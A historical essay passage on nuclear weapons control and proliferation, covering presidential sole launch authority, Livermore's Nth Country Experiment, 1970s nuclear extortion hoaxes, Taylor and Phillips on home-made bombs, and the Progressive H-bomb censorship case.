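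Even so, the measures solved a large part of the problem without anyone having to identify the madman in advance. They worked because a government can count, guard and lock its nuclear weapons and knows who holds each one, so it does not have to trust any single person below the top of the chain of command. The same approach is much weaker against an insider who can take a small amount of a pathogen that can be grown into more, as the FBI believes a government scientist did before the anthrax letters of 2001.

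### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman missiles. He told Radiolab that he was satisfied with the checks on crews like his own, but it bothered him that the course didn't cover checks on the president. After class he asked the instructor about this, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing.

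Hering wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would have to put blind faith in one man's judgement, health and personality. The Air Force pulled him out of the course about six days before graduation. Superiors told him he had no need to know. One official offered to tear up the letter and forget the matter, but Hering refused. The Air Force then withheld his promotion, stopped his flying, took away his security clearance and permanently disqualified him from the human reliability program, which was meant to catch unstable officers. When he had used up his appeals, it forced him to retire, and he became a truck driver.

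General Russell Dougherty, the head of Strategic Air Command, defended the decision, saying that whenever Hering promised to turn the key he added a condition, such as that the order be legal or the launch morally necessary. Hering says this is false, and that he only wanted to hear that a check existed. But his letter did ask how he could know he was taking part in "a justifiable act", so Dougherty's suspicion is understandable. The military logic is also coherent. Sonya McMullen, a launch officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if the other side doubts there will be a response, and an enemy might well doubt it if junior officers could decide for themselves whether to launch.

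That explains why Hering could not be the check on the president, but not why there should be no check higher up. Radiolab put his question to William Perry, defence secretary under President Clinton. Perry said that a president may ask for advice and ignore it, and that nobody has the right to countermand the order. He agreed that the president could go ahead even if everybody in the room thought it a bad idea.

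The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a safeguard against the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Groves informed Truman that a third bomb would soon be ready, and Truman ordered that nobody drop another without his express permission. This moved the decision from the generals to the president alone. Cirincione stresses in *Why Was Nagasaki the Last City Bombed?* that Truman had never really decided to use the first two bombs and had only let a military plan go forward. In 1974, during the Watergate scandal, President Nixon told two congressmen that he could go into the next room, pick up a telephone and have 60 million people dead in twenty minutes.

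### For and against sole authority

The main argument for leaving the decision to one person is that there would be little time to make it. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes and missiles from submarines in perhaps half that. Once officers have detected the attack and briefed the president, he may have less than ten minutes to decide. Congress could not meet in that time, and most critics of sole authority accept this.

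Critics object that the argument covers only retaliation. A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first usually has time to consult, but the law does not oblige him to. Some critics also doubt the need for haste in retaliation, because the United States received false warnings of attack several times during the Cold War. Perry would scrap the land-based missiles, which a president must launch quickly or risk losing, and rely on submarines and bombers. Defenders answer that a president can already choose to wait, and that having both a fast and a slow option strengthens deterrence. Dumbacher adds in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to remain free to use its own on their behalf.

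It is unclear whether the military would obey an insane order. Officers must refuse illegal orders, and the laws of war require an attack to be necessary and proportionate. Robert Kehler, who once commanded the American nuclear forces, has written that officers must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to discussion and a changed order than to refusal. Cirincione says flatly that the military would carry out an insane order. This has never been tested, but an officer who remembers Hering has little reason to expect that hesitating would be rewarded.

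Since 2016 a few members of Congress have proposed restricting first use. Sirota, in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, quotes the current bill, which would forbid spending federal money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised the strike. He thinks it would also give commanders grounds to refuse an order. Representative Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, told Radiolab that he had introduced it expecting Hillary Clinton to win the 2016 election. He said a future president might have poor judgement or Alzheimer's disease. McMullen saw the appeal of a check but worried that it would put doubt in an adversary's mind.

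The bill has made little progress. Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, a partisan opinion piece, reports that the 2025 version has 26 co-sponsors in the House and seven in the Senate, and has had no hearings. Dumbacher cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority, but expects no change under current politics. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* notes that it is also unsettled whether Congress has the constitutional power to limit the president in this way.

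The war with Iran revived the argument in 2026. In April a retired CIA analyst claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had blocked President Trump from using the nuclear codes. The White House called this false. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* found nothing to corroborate it and noted that no officer has a formal veto. The story still spread widely, perhaps because people assume such a veto must exist. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump shows many of the psychological traits that might lead a leader to use nuclear weapons unwisely. They judged him from a distance, which is a weak basis for a diagnosis. A launch officer whose superiors had similar doubts about him could lose his post the same day, but no such procedure applies to a president.

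On 15 October Trump told the broadcaster Newsmax, "No, I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to," according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rules out use of nuclear weapons against Iran*. Two weeks later more than 200 civil society groups still asked Congress to step in. Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* reports that they contrasted this statement with his earlier threats and noted that he often changes his mind. Under the present rules, he can decide to use nuclear weapons without asking anyone.

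## The Nth Country Experiment, 1964 to 1967

The men who vetted the Smyth Report in 1945 had to guess how much a group of outsiders could work out on its own. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons, began testing this. It asked two young physicists who knew almost nothing about such weapons to design one from published sources, and added a third physicist the next year.

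The Livermore laboratory was thinking of small countries, not individuals. While only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, American analysts wondered which country would be fourth. After France tested a bomb in 1960, they began to speak of the "Nth country", meaning an unknown number of further nuclear powers. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, describes this background but notes that historians do not yet fully know why Livermore's managers approved the project. The Guardian later called the project a US Army experiment, and Nautilus credits the Pentagon, but Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, pointed out that civilian scientists ran the laboratory for the Atomic Energy Commission,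 a civilian agency.

James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer, coordinated the technical correspondence and edited the results. His *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) reprinted the physicists' instructions, which were to find out whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no contact with classified information. The explosive had to have a "militarily significant yield", meaning only that a few such bombs should give a small nation some weight in its foreign relations.

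### Three physicists and a committee

David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden had all received their doctorates in 1964, for work unrelated to bombs. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had once seen a chain reaction modeled with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden had studied liquid helium. He crammed all the nuclear physics he could before his interview for a post at Livermore, and was puzzled that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew. He understood why when he learned that the experiment needed physicists with no weapons experience.

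The three participants could use anything in the open literature. But American law made any design information secret as soon as someone produced it, so they needed security clearances to keep their own notebooks. They also tried to avoid other people's classified work, which was awkward inside a weapons laboratory. Selden once heard a colleague next door begin to explain something at a blackboard, and walked away. He and Dobson later wrote down every such incident they could remember and listed the buildings they had entered.

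A committee of Livermore specialists played the small country's support staff. The physicists could ask it for a calculation or an experiment, but only in writing. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might otherwise have given something away. The committee answered only the question it received, which Frank compared to a New Englander telling a tourist that a road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

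Another rule, which matters more for what the experiment can prove, was that the physicists should assume any material could be made into any shape. This removed the problems of obtaining the ingredients and making the parts. The physicists had to produce a design on paper, and somebody else in the imaginary country would do the rest.

The laboratory expected the design to take a year. The three had a first complete version in December 1965 and thought they could finish in a month or two, but the work took another year. They later wrote that if they had known this, they would have handed in a version based on what they understood in 1965. Part of the delay came from their fear of looking foolish to the senior staff who answered their questions. They had also picked the harder of the two kinds of bomb used in 1945, partly because they found it a more "appealing problem". F. S. Eby and Lawrence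 Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

Dobson and Pipkorn worked half-time, Selden worked full-time, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Together they spent about three person-years, almost half of it on the final report and other paperwork.

The "test" on 10 April 1967 was hypothetical. The laboratory told the physicists to assume that their bomb had been tested and gave them the results, but nobody built or exploded anything. The committee held a small party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

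### Would it have worked?

Most popular accounts treat the result as a clear success. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober 2003), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that helped make the experiment famous, summed it up as showing that three postdoctoral researchers "with no nuclear knowledge" could design a working bomb. This slightly overstates their ignorance, since Selden had taken a semester of experimental nuclear physics from a professor who had worked at Los Alamos. The usual evidence for success is Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank told them after the last briefing that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

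In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Alex Wellerstein (2012) found nothing in the censored summary to suggest that anyone except the three physicists thought the design would work as expected. He did find the review by Eby and Germain, who wrote that Livermore's own calculations, made with computer programs the three did not have, disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". Wellerstein also thought the Hiroshima comparison nearly meaningless, because "the same order of magnitude" could cover a much weaker explosion. He guessed that the design would have yielded a few kilotons at most, compared with about 15 at Hiroshima. He admitted that this was a hunch, based on his doubt that three new physics PhDs had enough of the right skills between them.

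Dobson's story also has a problem with timing. According to the laboratory's reports, the physicists received the test results in April 1967, before they toured Washington to brief officials. In the popular version, they toured for months without knowing how they had done. Perhaps the results were hard to interpret and Frank later explained them plainly, or perhaps Dobson's memory had simplified events after more than thirty years. Either way, the remark is weak evidence for a particular yield.

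Better evidence appeared in January 2025, when the National Security Archive published the 1969 report, which includes a transcript of the briefing. It also published a State Department notice inviting officials to hear the briefing. Frank told his audiences, who all had clearances, that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the physicists had used no secret sources, and they had succeeded. One of the listed questions from the briefings was whether the laboratory was surprised at "the successful outcome". The State Department official who wrote the notice had already attended a briefing and called the resulting design "workable".

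This answers part of Wellerstein's objection by showing that the laboratory itself counted the experiment as a success. It doesn't contradict Eby and Germain, because a bomb can explode with much less force than its designers predicted. The design would probably have worked to some degree, but nobody without a clearance can say how well.

Outsiders can't check the result because the Department of Energy still withholds the list of published sources that the physicists used, most of the design, the test results and Frank's main conclusions. At the briefings, the two designers were asked what they would tell their spies to steal, given what they now knew, and the department has blacked out the answer. The National Security Archive has appealed, arguing that the department may be withholding things it released years ago, though the Archive accepts that weapon design information deserves special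 protection.

### The parts that headlines leave out

The physicists could ignore the cost of making a bomb, but Frank's summary includes an estimate by C. R. Henry, another member of the laboratory. Henry estimated that a reactor and the plants to process its fuel would cost about $60 million in the prices of the time. Running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. A separate complex to turn the plutonium into five to ten weapons a year would need about ten buildings and another 400 staff.

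Henry called the estimate for the reactor minimal. He assumed that the country would buy whatever it could on the world market and already had an arms factory to house the weapons complex, and he did not estimate how long construction would take. Even so, $60 million was less than a sixth of what Hanford had cost during the war. That was low enough to encourage a government, but one person could not have paid it or employed the several hundred people needed.

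The physicists were also less ordinary than "three postdocs" suggests. When someone asked during the briefings whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank in effect said no, according to the National Security Archive. Livermore was selective in hiring, especially of postdoctoral researchers, who had to have shown that they could do independent research. Frank put the three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics.

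### What the experiment measured

The most sweeping popular claim is that by 1967 anyone could design a bomb. Nautilus limits the claim to any country with a library, machined metal and electronics, and the experiment reasonably supports that version. A state that could afford a plutonium plant could usually find a few good physicists, so keeping the design secret was a weak defence against a determined government.

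The experiment gives much less support to the claim that anyone could design a bomb. It is better evidence than an anecdote, because the laboratory controlled and recorded what information reached the physicists. But it tested only one team, and an able one, so the result can't show how often such teams would fail or how a weaker team would do. The work took three person-years, but that doesn't mean one person could have done it in three years. The three physicists had each other's help, a large computer and a committee of weapons experts who carried out the calculations they asked for but wouldn't tell them which to request.

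Some of the experiment's conditions made the job harder than it would be for a real country. Frank thought that keeping the physicists apart from other staff deprived them of the "vital feedback process" of explaining and defending their work to colleagues. A small country would have let its physicists talk to its engineers, and probably would not have had them work half-time. It is hard to say whether these handicaps outweighed the help.

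Nautilus also concludes that the experiment showed that the limiting factor is fissile material, not know-how. That is probably true, but the experiment couldn't have shown it, because the three physicists were told to assume they had the material. The argument rests on Henry's estimate and on what has happened since. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The difficulty of making fissile material would help explain this, but so would treaties, alliances and countries not wanting the bomb.

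### Frank's doubt about blueprints

Frank opened the briefings by recalling the postwar belief that the bomb had a single secret, which somebody could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper". He said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer and at least as important.

People now quote this remark against the idea that bomb design is easy, even though Frank was about to announce that three beginners had designed a bomb. The remark is compatible with that result because Frank was talking about how people come to understand a design, and his physicists did not copy one. They spent more than two years learning why a bomb works, and by their own account, late in the project they reached a new level of understanding that they hadn't known existed. Someone with a stolen drawing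 would have skipped that learning and might not have known what to do when something went wrong.

But the experiment is evidence against the stronger claim that people can learn to design a bomb only from those who have already designed one. The three had almost no contact with such people. Selden met the physicist Richard Feynman in 1966 and heard him reminisce about Los Alamos, but reported that the encounter involved no classified information.

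### MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi made the fullest case that written knowledge is not enough. A later version of their study, a chapter by MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines*, relies on three bodies of evidence.

In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for Los Alamos had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, working mostly on problems the physicists had not foreseen. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that Oppenheimer's estimate for the theoretical work was fairly good. Its three young physicists did roughly the job he had in mind, though they had two decades of published research to draw on and knew that a bomb was possible. Most of the Los Alamos staff did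 work that the experiment's rules excluded.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers told them that even the best computer programs left out important pieces of physics. One said that the programs explained 95 percent of what happens at best, and sometimes only half. To fill the gap, designers relied on judgement they had built up by predicting the results of test explosions and finding out how wrong they were. They faced a possible ban on testing, which gave them a reason to stress how much they learned from tests, and they worked on far more refined weapons than a small country would need at first. Still, their account fits Eby and Germain's objection to the Nth Country physicists' confidence in their prediction, because people who have never seen a test have little to base such confidence on.

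The third body of evidence is how the bomb spread to other countries. British scientists had gained first-hand experience at Los Alamos, yet Britain took longer to build its bomb than the Manhattan Project had. From the mid-1970s, Iraq bought specialised equipment abroad, searched the open literature thoroughly and obtained relevant computer programs. By 1991 it had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but had not settled on a practical one. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite one assessment that attributes this to a lack of skilled people, but they concede that Iraq had other problems. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that may have been meant to supply Iraq's plutonium, which forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, and it was still short of fissile material ten years later. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the delay was due to a lack of skill.

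Dennis notes that Livermore's first two test devices fizzled, even though the laboratory's designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge when they started in 1952. One device failed to knock down the tower it stood on. But the designers were deliberately trying something new, so the failures are better evidence that experts can go wrong with novel designs than that these designers could not have repeated an old one.

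The Nth Country Experiment can neither refute nor confirm MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because most of the skill they describe lies in making and testing things, which the experiment didn't include. A fairer test would use several teams of differing ability and have them do the practical work. Running that test with nuclear weapons would be unethical, but researchers have since run randomised trials on a similar question, whether AI systems help novices with laboratory biology.

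MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a programme but does not necessarily stop it. Anyone starting now knows that a bomb is possible, and can learn some of the skills in the nuclear power industry or from work with conventional explosives. They also note that every well-documented programme since 1945 was meant to produce a first bomb that would lead to a modern arsenal. Someone who wanted only a crude explosion, and who had bought or stolen the fissile material, might avoid much of the work, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that such an attempt would succeed.

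Wellerstein thinks the experiment is "probably useless" for judging the danger from terrorists, because a terrorist might be satisfied with a fraction of the yield that a small country would want, and would have no reason to choose a difficult design because it was interesting. He adds that when a Princeton student produced a bomb design in 1976, critics had the same doubts about whether it would work as its designer predicted. Selden, who went on to design weapons and became chief scientist of the Air Force, was more worried. After the attacks of September 2001, he told Stober that a terrorist group could certainly do it "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

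## The home-made bomb scare of the 1970s

In 1970, three years after the Livermore physicists finished their design, the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a letter, typed in red, on the windscreen of his car. The writer claimed to have hidden a nuclear bomb in the city and demanded money and safe passage out of the country. The science in the letter was garbled, but a second, handwritten note contained a drawing of the bomb that an expert judged roughly accurate. The Atomic Energy Commission had no procedure for such a threat, and the police could not risk ignoring it.

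The second note also had a return address. According to Cameron Reed's article on the government's nuclear search team, the police went there and found an abandoned house. Neighbours mentioned a boy who mowed the lawn. The boy, who was 14, had handwriting that matched the note, and there was no bomb.

Until then, officials had worried mainly about Soviet agents and unstable officers. Now they also had to think about private citizens, and they had no quick way to tell whether a letter came from a child or from someone with a bomb.

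### The search team

More hoaxes followed, and Fred Jessen, a scientist at Livermore, fitted out a van with radiation detectors in case one of the threats was real. In May 1974 the FBI received a letter threatening a nuclear explosion in Boston unless $200,000 was paid. The government sent scientists to look for the bomb, but the threat turned out to be another hoax. The scientists and their equipment landed at different airports, and nobody had brought the power drills needed to install the detectors in the rented vans, according to a 2023 history of the search team in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by two officials of the department in charge of the team.

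This embarrassment led to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team. *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009) includes the team's founding document, a memo of 18 November 1974 that made the Atomic Energy Commission's Nevada office responsible for finding stolen weapons and material and for responding to bomb threats. Reed dates the team to 1975. Its members kept their ordinary jobs at the weapons laboratories and agreed to travel in an emergency. The government first acknowledged the team in 1977, when it realised the team would have to work with local police.

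In 1975 someone threatened to blow up New York unless paid $30 million, and enclosed a drawing that investigators thought showed some knowledge of nuclear physics. The FBI left a dummy ransom, which nobody collected. Later that year a man who signed himself "Fision" told the Union Oil Company that he had hidden a nuclear bomb on one of its properties around Los Angeles. A search team went through the company's offices with detectors concealed in briefcases and found nothing. The FBI caught the man, and he went to prison.

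The intelligence historian Richelson later listed 103 nuclear extortion threats from 1970 to 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists. There is no sign that any of them involved a real nuclear bomb. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit* reported in 1986 that the FBI had investigated more than 70 threats. The team had responded to 20 of them, and all but one of those were hoaxes. Reed counts about 350 threats since 1970, but he includes threats to attack reactors or scatter radioactive material. He calls virtually all of them hoaxes.

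The exception in the 1986 count was a theft in 1979, when an employee of a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, stole about 66 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. He left a vial of it for the manager and demanded $100,000, threatening to send more vials to newspapers and anti-nuclear groups. He did not claim to have a bomb, and low-enriched uranium, which is reactor fuel, cannot produce a nuclear explosion. A psycholinguist and the team's scientists correctly concluded from his letter that he had no technical training and probably worked at the plant. After his arrest, he led the authorities to the uranium in a nearby field.

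These figures are better evidence about extortionists than about terrorists, because someone who had a bomb and wanted to kill people would have no reason to write first. Still, the list shows that plenty of people were willing to threaten a city, and that none of them, as far as anyone knows, could have carried out the threat.

A non-nuclear bomb surprised the team in 1980. A gambler who said he had lost $750,000 at Harvey's casino, near Lake Tahoe in Nevada, had a box containing nearly half a ton of dynamite delivered there and demanded $3 million. He had fitted it with several independent triggers. Specialists studied it for more than 30 hours and then tried to disable it, but it exploded and destroyed much of the evacuated building. A private person could clearly master difficult engineering when he could get the explosive he needed.

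### Theodore Taylor's argument

Theodore Taylor did more than anyone else to get the home-made bomb taken seriously as a worry. *Declaration of Dr. Theodore B. Taylor*, a sworn statement for a dispute over a university reactor, records that he worked on the design of nuclear explosives at Los Alamos from 1949 to 1956. He later became deputy scientific director of a Pentagon agency for atomic weapons, and then a consultant on how to keep nuclear material out of the wrong hands. The writer John McPhee profiled him in *The New Yorker* in December 1973, and the profile became a book, *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974).

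Taylor told McPhee that the supposed secrets of bomb design had been public for years. He thought one clever person or a small group could make a crude bomb if they had fissile material. Since nobody could retract the information, the government's best chance of preventing this was to stop anyone from stealing the material.

Taylor and Mason Willrich, a law professor, worked out the policy in *Nuclear Theft: Risks and Safeguards* (1974). They worried mostly about the future, because the nuclear industry planned to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and put it back into reactors. Used fuel is so radioactive that a thief would have trouble handling it. Extracted plutonium lacks that protection, and the industry would store and transport large amounts of it. Willrich and Taylor thought that adequate protection would be fairly cheap if planning began at once. Opponents of nuclear power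 soon quoted them, though the two men were not campaigning against it.

Companies' handling of enriched uranium and plutonium gave some reason for worry. According to Physics Today (1969), the early rules for private industry had stressed the materials' monetary value, since they were worth ten times their weight in gold. Insurance could repay a company for a theft, but it wouldn't stop the thief from using the material in a bomb. Some plants had also reported unexpectedly large losses of material, and in 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission appointed a panel to re-examine the problem. These losses were not necessarily thefts, but a company that cannot account for its material may not notice when somebody steals it.

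William Higinbotham, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory who had advised the commission's own safeguards office, accepted most of Taylor's case in *A bomb designer's treatise, and his profile*, his November 1974 review of both books. He wrote that Taylor "pretty well disposes of" the belief that a dissident group could not make a bomb even if it had the material. He added that the commission had been presenting similar information for years, but in "cool technical papers" at professional meetings.

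Higinbotham saw more room for argument about whether anyone would want to do it and what would follow if they did. Government plants had held large amounts of usable material for decades, so anyone who wanted to steal some had attractive targets. He thought everybody would agree that an attack was unlikely, but he thought history was no guide to how unlikely. He did agree with Willrich and Taylor about the remedy. He estimated that good protection would add far less to the cost of electricity than the recent rise in oil prices had.

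Other specialists came to agree partly with Taylor. A RAND report of 1977 called the idea that someone outside a government programme could design and build a crude bomb "a good deal more plausible now", a much weaker claim than that it would be easy. The doubters McPhee mentions had a better argument than they got credit for, which was the argument about tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi later developed. Taylor had spent seven years among the best bomb designers in the world, and people with that much practice often forget what beginners find hard.

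His main recommendation, to guard the plutonium, holds despite this objection. It is essential if anyone with plutonium can easily make a bomb, and it is still the cheapest precaution if making one is merely possible.

### The student with a bomb on paper

John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton physics student with poor marks, read McPhee's book in a seminar on arms control and decided to find out whether Taylor was right. He reasoned that if even he could design a plausible bomb from public sources, almost any intelligent person could, and the government would have to guard plutonium better. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise the project but refused to give him secret information. Phillips used declassified books and reports, and telephoned companies under false pretences. He handed in the paper in May 1976, and Dyson gave it an A and then took it out of circulation.

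Another student told a local newspaper, and the national press picked up the story. Taylor, then at Princeton, encouraged Phillips to cooperate because he hoped the publicity would help stop France from selling nuclear technology to Pakistan. In February 1977 someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to get the design. *National Insecurity*, a 1980 article by Strasser in the Harvard student newspaper, also describes this request. Phillips refused and went to the FBI, and Senator William Proxmire used the incident to embarrass the French government. The request is weak evidence of the design's quality, since the embassy had presumably learned of the design from the newspapers.

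Retellings exaggerated the story. Some newspapers implied that Phillips had built a bomb, and Time wrote that the government had to classify his paper and that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap him. Like many websites, Xataka On's *A Princeton Student Wrote a Paper in 1977* wrongly says that the FBI confiscated the paper. That claim may have come from Dyson's decision to withdraw the paper, combined with Phillips's own visit to the FBI.

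Nobody reviewed the design nearly as thoroughly as Livermore reviewed the work of its three physicists. A few experts gave opinions, which differed widely. Press text from the time, reproduced by Knowol, quotes Frank Chilton, a Californian nuclear physicist, as saying that Phillips had overcome "some of the major pitfalls". The website We Are The Mighty turns this into a judgement that the bomb would probably work. Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that the Los Alamos theorist Hans Bethe dismissed the design as worthless. Dyson wrote in his memoirs that the sketch was too rough for it to be meaningful to ask whether it would explode. He was frightened by how quickly a 20-year-old had collected the information.

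As Dyson pointed out, Phillips showed that a student could find a great deal of information in public sources, but not that he could turn it into a working design. Phillips was also less ordinary than he suggested, since he was studying physics at Princeton, supervised by one of the world's leading physicists.

Phillips, who wore the tiger suit at Princeton football games, never had any plutonium. In *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton's alumni magazine, Lange jokes that the mascot was only some plutonium short of blowing up a city. The column gives the cost of the bomb as $2,000, but at ten times the price of gold, the plutonium alone would have cost far more, even if somebody had been willing to sell it.

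### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The article's author, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist and anti-nuclear campaigner who had taken five university courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. He worked from encyclopaedia articles, interviews and visits to weapons plants. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, his later account of the case, Morland (1999) says he wanted to show that nuclear secrets were "a hoax", and that people had to understand the arsenal before they could get rid of it.

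Phillips's fame had made some scientists wary of such projects. When Morland asked the Federation of American Scientists for help, its director, Jeremy Stone, asked whether he wanted to be "the Phillips of Princeton on the hydrogen bomb". Morland nodded, and Stone turned him down. The exchange appears in the federation's *Is the H-Bomb Secret Out?* (1979), which reprints its submissions to the court. George Rathjens, a former chairman of the federation, later saw Morland's draft and urged the editors not to publish it. When they ignored him, he sent it to the Department of Energy.

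The department offered to rewrite the article without the parts it considered secret, but the editors refused. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication, saying he would want to think hard before he gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda. According to Morland, a television newsreader that night described the article as instructions for anyone who might like to build a hydrogen bomb in his garage.

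The government feared that the design would help a country that already had atomic bombs and wanted something bigger, not a lone builder. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so only somebody who already has atomic bombs can use the design. Warren wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". But much of the public thought the case was about a lone actor in a garage, and Morland found that most people still remembered it that way twenty years later.

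The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about weapon design secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen working from public sources. Its lawyers argued that combining public facts could create a secret, and that Morland's article also contained a core of information that nobody had published. Their most impressive witness was Bethe, who swore that publication would "substantially hasten" the development of hydrogen bombs in countries that lacked them. Bethe had himself been censored in 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* destroy several thousand copies of an issue containing his article on the hydrogen bomb.

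The magazine replied that the constitution forbids the government to stop a publication in advance based on guesswork, and that any diligent reader could find the same information. Its expert witnesses also included Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at Livermore, who said that the article would save a foreign design team only a few days. His colleague Ray Kidder said that the details not already public would make no significant difference to national security. Warren had to choose between each side's experts without hearing them cross-examined, because he decided on written statements and legal argument. He rejected a proposal to appoint a panel of independent experts on the grounds that it would only add more opinions.

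### Unequal mistakes

In late March Warren sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources, and credited Morland with the skill to recognise what mattered. He wrote that the article would not enable anyone to build a bomb at home, but might help a medium-sized country avoid some approaches that would fail.

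He then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly banning the article would seriously harm the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could undo. He called this the "disparity of risk". He also saw no reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

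This is a serious argument, and people still use versions of it about other dangerous technologies. But it compares how bad the two mistakes would be without considering how likely each one is. By that reasoning, a judge could ban almost any publication if somebody could describe a terrible enough consequence. If DeWitt was right that the article would save a few days, the risk the government warned of was much smaller than Warren supposed. Warren could have asked the rival experts to narrow their disagreement, as the federation later proposed.

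Before issuing the order, he gave both sides a last chance to settle through mediators, which was also the federation's idea. The government accepted, but the magazine declined. Stone had warned in his brief that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. Governments and scientists later had such a dispute over research on viruses.

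### How the ban collapsed

The ban became harder to defend as the case went on. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the government reclassified the reports and closed the library. Warren ruled that the government had released the reports by mistake and that this did not make them public. He kept the ban in place with a secret opinion that Morland and his editors could not read.

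Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory pointed out in a letter to a senator that, by fighting the article in court, the government was confirming that Morland had got the design substantially right, which no reader could have known otherwise. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but a student newspaper printed it.

Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a long letter to another senator describing what he had worked out for himself. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published the letter on 16 September 1979, and the government dropped its case. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the matter on 1 October, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. *The Progressive* printed the article unchanged in its November issue.

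Because the case ended this way, no higher court decided whether the government may suppress something a private citizen has worked out from public sources, or whether, as the government argued late in the case, the constitution does not protect technical data at all. The law that makes such information secret from birth is still in force, and the constitutional objection to it remains unresolved. Warren's opinion is still only a single trial judge's ruling on a preliminary order, and both sides in later disputes can use it.

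The predicted harm is easier to assess. Morland observed more than two decades later that the same five countries still had acknowledged hydrogen bombs. Dyson, who had first told him that millions of people would suffer, later wrote that ending the mystery might have slowed the arms race. Morland's count leaves out India's disputed claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998 and predates North Korea's first such claim, in 2016. But there is no good evidence that either country needed his article. The case for publication proved stronger than Warren expected, although one lucky outcome does not show that publishing was safe. It helped that anyone who used the article would still have needed an atomic bomb and a large industry.

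Morland and his editors agreed with Taylor on the main practical question. They believed that any agreement to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons would have to control materials, not information.

### Guarding the material

The government had begun paying more attention to nuclear material before either book appeared. In April 1974, a month before the Boston letter, President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, signed an order on protecting such material inside the United States. He noted Nixon's special concern about sabotage, plutonium contamination and armed attacks by terrorists. Over the rest of the decade, regulators tightened the rules for guarding and transporting material that could be used in a bomb.

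The larger change was to the plan that had alarmed Willrich and Taylor, which was to use plutonium as commercial fuel. In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely postponed the commercial extraction of plutonium from used fuel. CCNR's *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection of extracts published by a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, quotes a warning from that year that such commercial use would expose weapons material to "diversion and theft". Carter worried chiefly that other countries might follow the American example and use the plutonium for bombs, but his decision also meant there would be much less for a thief to steal in the United States.

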